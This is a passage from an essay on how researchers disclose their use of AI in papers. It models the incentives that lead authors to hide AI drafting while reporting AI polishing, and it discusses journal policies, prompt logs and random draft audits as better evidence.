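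A detailed disclosure would help readers of research more than a bare admission that AI was used. De Bie advises mathematicians to name the model, the section or theorem it worked on, and whether it explored ideas, found a proof or reviewed one. He adds that "proofreading" is too vague, because it could mean checking the proof or checking the English. One author told him that AI had found a link the author had missed between their thesis and another of their papers. A reader could learn a good deal from such a sentence, but a cautious author would leave it out.

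### When honesty pays

A writer who cared only about her own interests would compare two costs. If she discloses, she pays a penalty for honesty, meaning whatever the admission costs her with editors and reviewers. If she hides her use of AI, she pays a sanction, but only if somebody catches her. So she discloses only when:

**chance of being caught × sanction > penalty for honesty**

Suppose a model drafted the physiotherapist's discussion section, and publication is worth 100 points to her. Disclosing the model's role would cut her chance of acceptance from 30% to 27%, an expected loss of 3 points. If she hid it and the journal caught her, she would lose the paper and some of her reputation, together worth 200 points. With a 1% chance of being caught, her expected loss from hiding it is only 2 points, so she hides it.

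If the model only polished her English, reviewers would hardly mind, and she would lose perhaps half a point by admitting it. Even if the sanction for hiding it were only 100 points, she would lose 1 point on average by hiding it, so she would disclose.

The same author under the same rule would therefore report the polishing and conceal the drafting. The JAMA Network figures are consistent with this, since 67.7% of disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language and 5.5% were for drafting, though polishing may simply be more common. If the calculation is roughly right, disclosures will be least complete about the uses readers most want to know about.

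The journal could persuade her to disclose the drafting by raising the chance of catching her above 1.5%, raising the sanction above 300 points, or cutting the penalty for disclosure below 2 points. But harsher sanctions also fall on wrongly accused authors, and using a detector to catch more authors who hide AI use usually means accusing more innocent ones.

Authors seem to worry that disclosing AI use will count against them. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper because people might judge them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals don't explain how they evaluate a disclosure. Authors may fear that a polished paper with an AI statement will score lower, or that an editor will wonder why they didn't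 use AI if their English is awkward.

It is harder to show that journals actually punish disclosure. In the JAMA Network study, manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review were more likely to have disclosed AI use than those accepted or sent back for revision. Disclosure may have counted against them, but weaker papers may also have involved more AI use, and the study can't separate these explanations.

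The calculation leaves out conscience and habit, which lead many people to disclose without any threat. It is also based on a fixed penalty, when the penalty probably shrinks as disclosure becomes normal. An AI statement that made a mathematician look odd in April would have been something half her colleagues were also writing by late November. That may be the most hopeful explanation for how quickly disclosure spread in mathematics, where readers can also check a proof without trusting the author's account of how she found it.

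### Better evidence than a statement

Certification avoids the penalty for honestly disclosing AI use. If every author signs a promise that she has checked every reference, reviewers can't tell from the signature who used AI, so nobody is penalized for signing. But the physiotherapist could truthfully sign whether she or the model had thought of the paper's main argument, so certification provides no evidence of the model's influence on it.

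Saved drafts and prompt logs come much closer to showing what the AI contributed. If the funding official recorded a 4 before opening the model, and the log shows the model recommending an 8, anyone can see that she moved most of the way to the AI's score when she settled on a 7. A document's revision history is weaker evidence but can still be useful, as it was at Hingham, where it showed how little time one pupil had spent on the script.

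A draft's value as evidence depends on when the writer made it. A "first draft" that a student copied by hand from a chatbot on her phone will look like her own work, which is why the AI Assessment Scale no longer asks for unedited versions. Logs can also have gaps, because a writer may use a second tool or, like the expert's team in the New Haven case, keep an incomplete record. A log that contains only accepted text would miss rejected suggestions that changed the writer's mind.

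Drafts also take a long time to read, so a journal could not examine every author's. It could ask all authors to keep their drafts and then inspect a random one in 50. If this exposed only half of the selected authors who were hiding something, it would raise the physiotherapist's chance of being caught from 1% to about 2%. She would then lose an average of 4 points by hiding and 3 by being honest, so she would disclose. Because the check is random, being selected would not put anyone under suspicion.

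A teacher who asks the Roman history student why she ranked her three causes as she did will soon find out whether she understands the essay, which is often what the teacher wants to know. Oral questioning doesn't reveal where the argument came from, though, because a student who took her causes from a model and studied them carefully may answer better than a shy one who worked them out alone. The funding official could also defend the 7 very well, and might sincerely believe it had always been her view.

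Instructions to evaluators can make honest disclosure less risky for authors, though they provide no evidence about AI's influence on the work. Guanlin Li examined 15 policy documents from 10 publishers, conferences and other bodies. Nine of the 10 bodies require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth bans AI-generated text. Only the publisher Wiley states that using AI is not a ground for rejection, and it says so in its advice to authors, which reviewers may never see. None of the 10 tells reviewers how to weigh a disclosure or gives authors a specific way to complain if a disclosure counted against them.

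He proposes that reviewers' instructions forbid marking a paper down merely because its authors used AI, explain how to read a disclosure, and apply to every kind of use from editing to drafting. He also proposes a channel for authors' complaints about AI disclosure. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman similarly argues that reviewers should be told AI use is no reason to reject a paper, and suggests awarding a badge for clear disclosures, as some journals do for open data.

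Li argues that disclosure is worth collecting even if it is never allowed to count against anyone, because a reviewer can still act on a specific concern about the work. If the physiotherapist discloses that a model cleaned her data, the reviewer should examine that work closely and reject the paper if the cleaning is faulty. But he should not lower his score because a model drafted two paragraphs he would otherwise have found clear.

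Reviewers may find that hard to do, since Li and colleagues' raters marked down texts that other people liked. A simpler protection is to control when reviewers see the statement. Wiley asks authors to put it in the cover letter, which only editors read, so it can't influence reviewers or inform readers. A journal could instead send reviewers any disclosure about data and methods with the manuscript, hold back the part about writing until they submit their scores, and print the whole statement in the published article.
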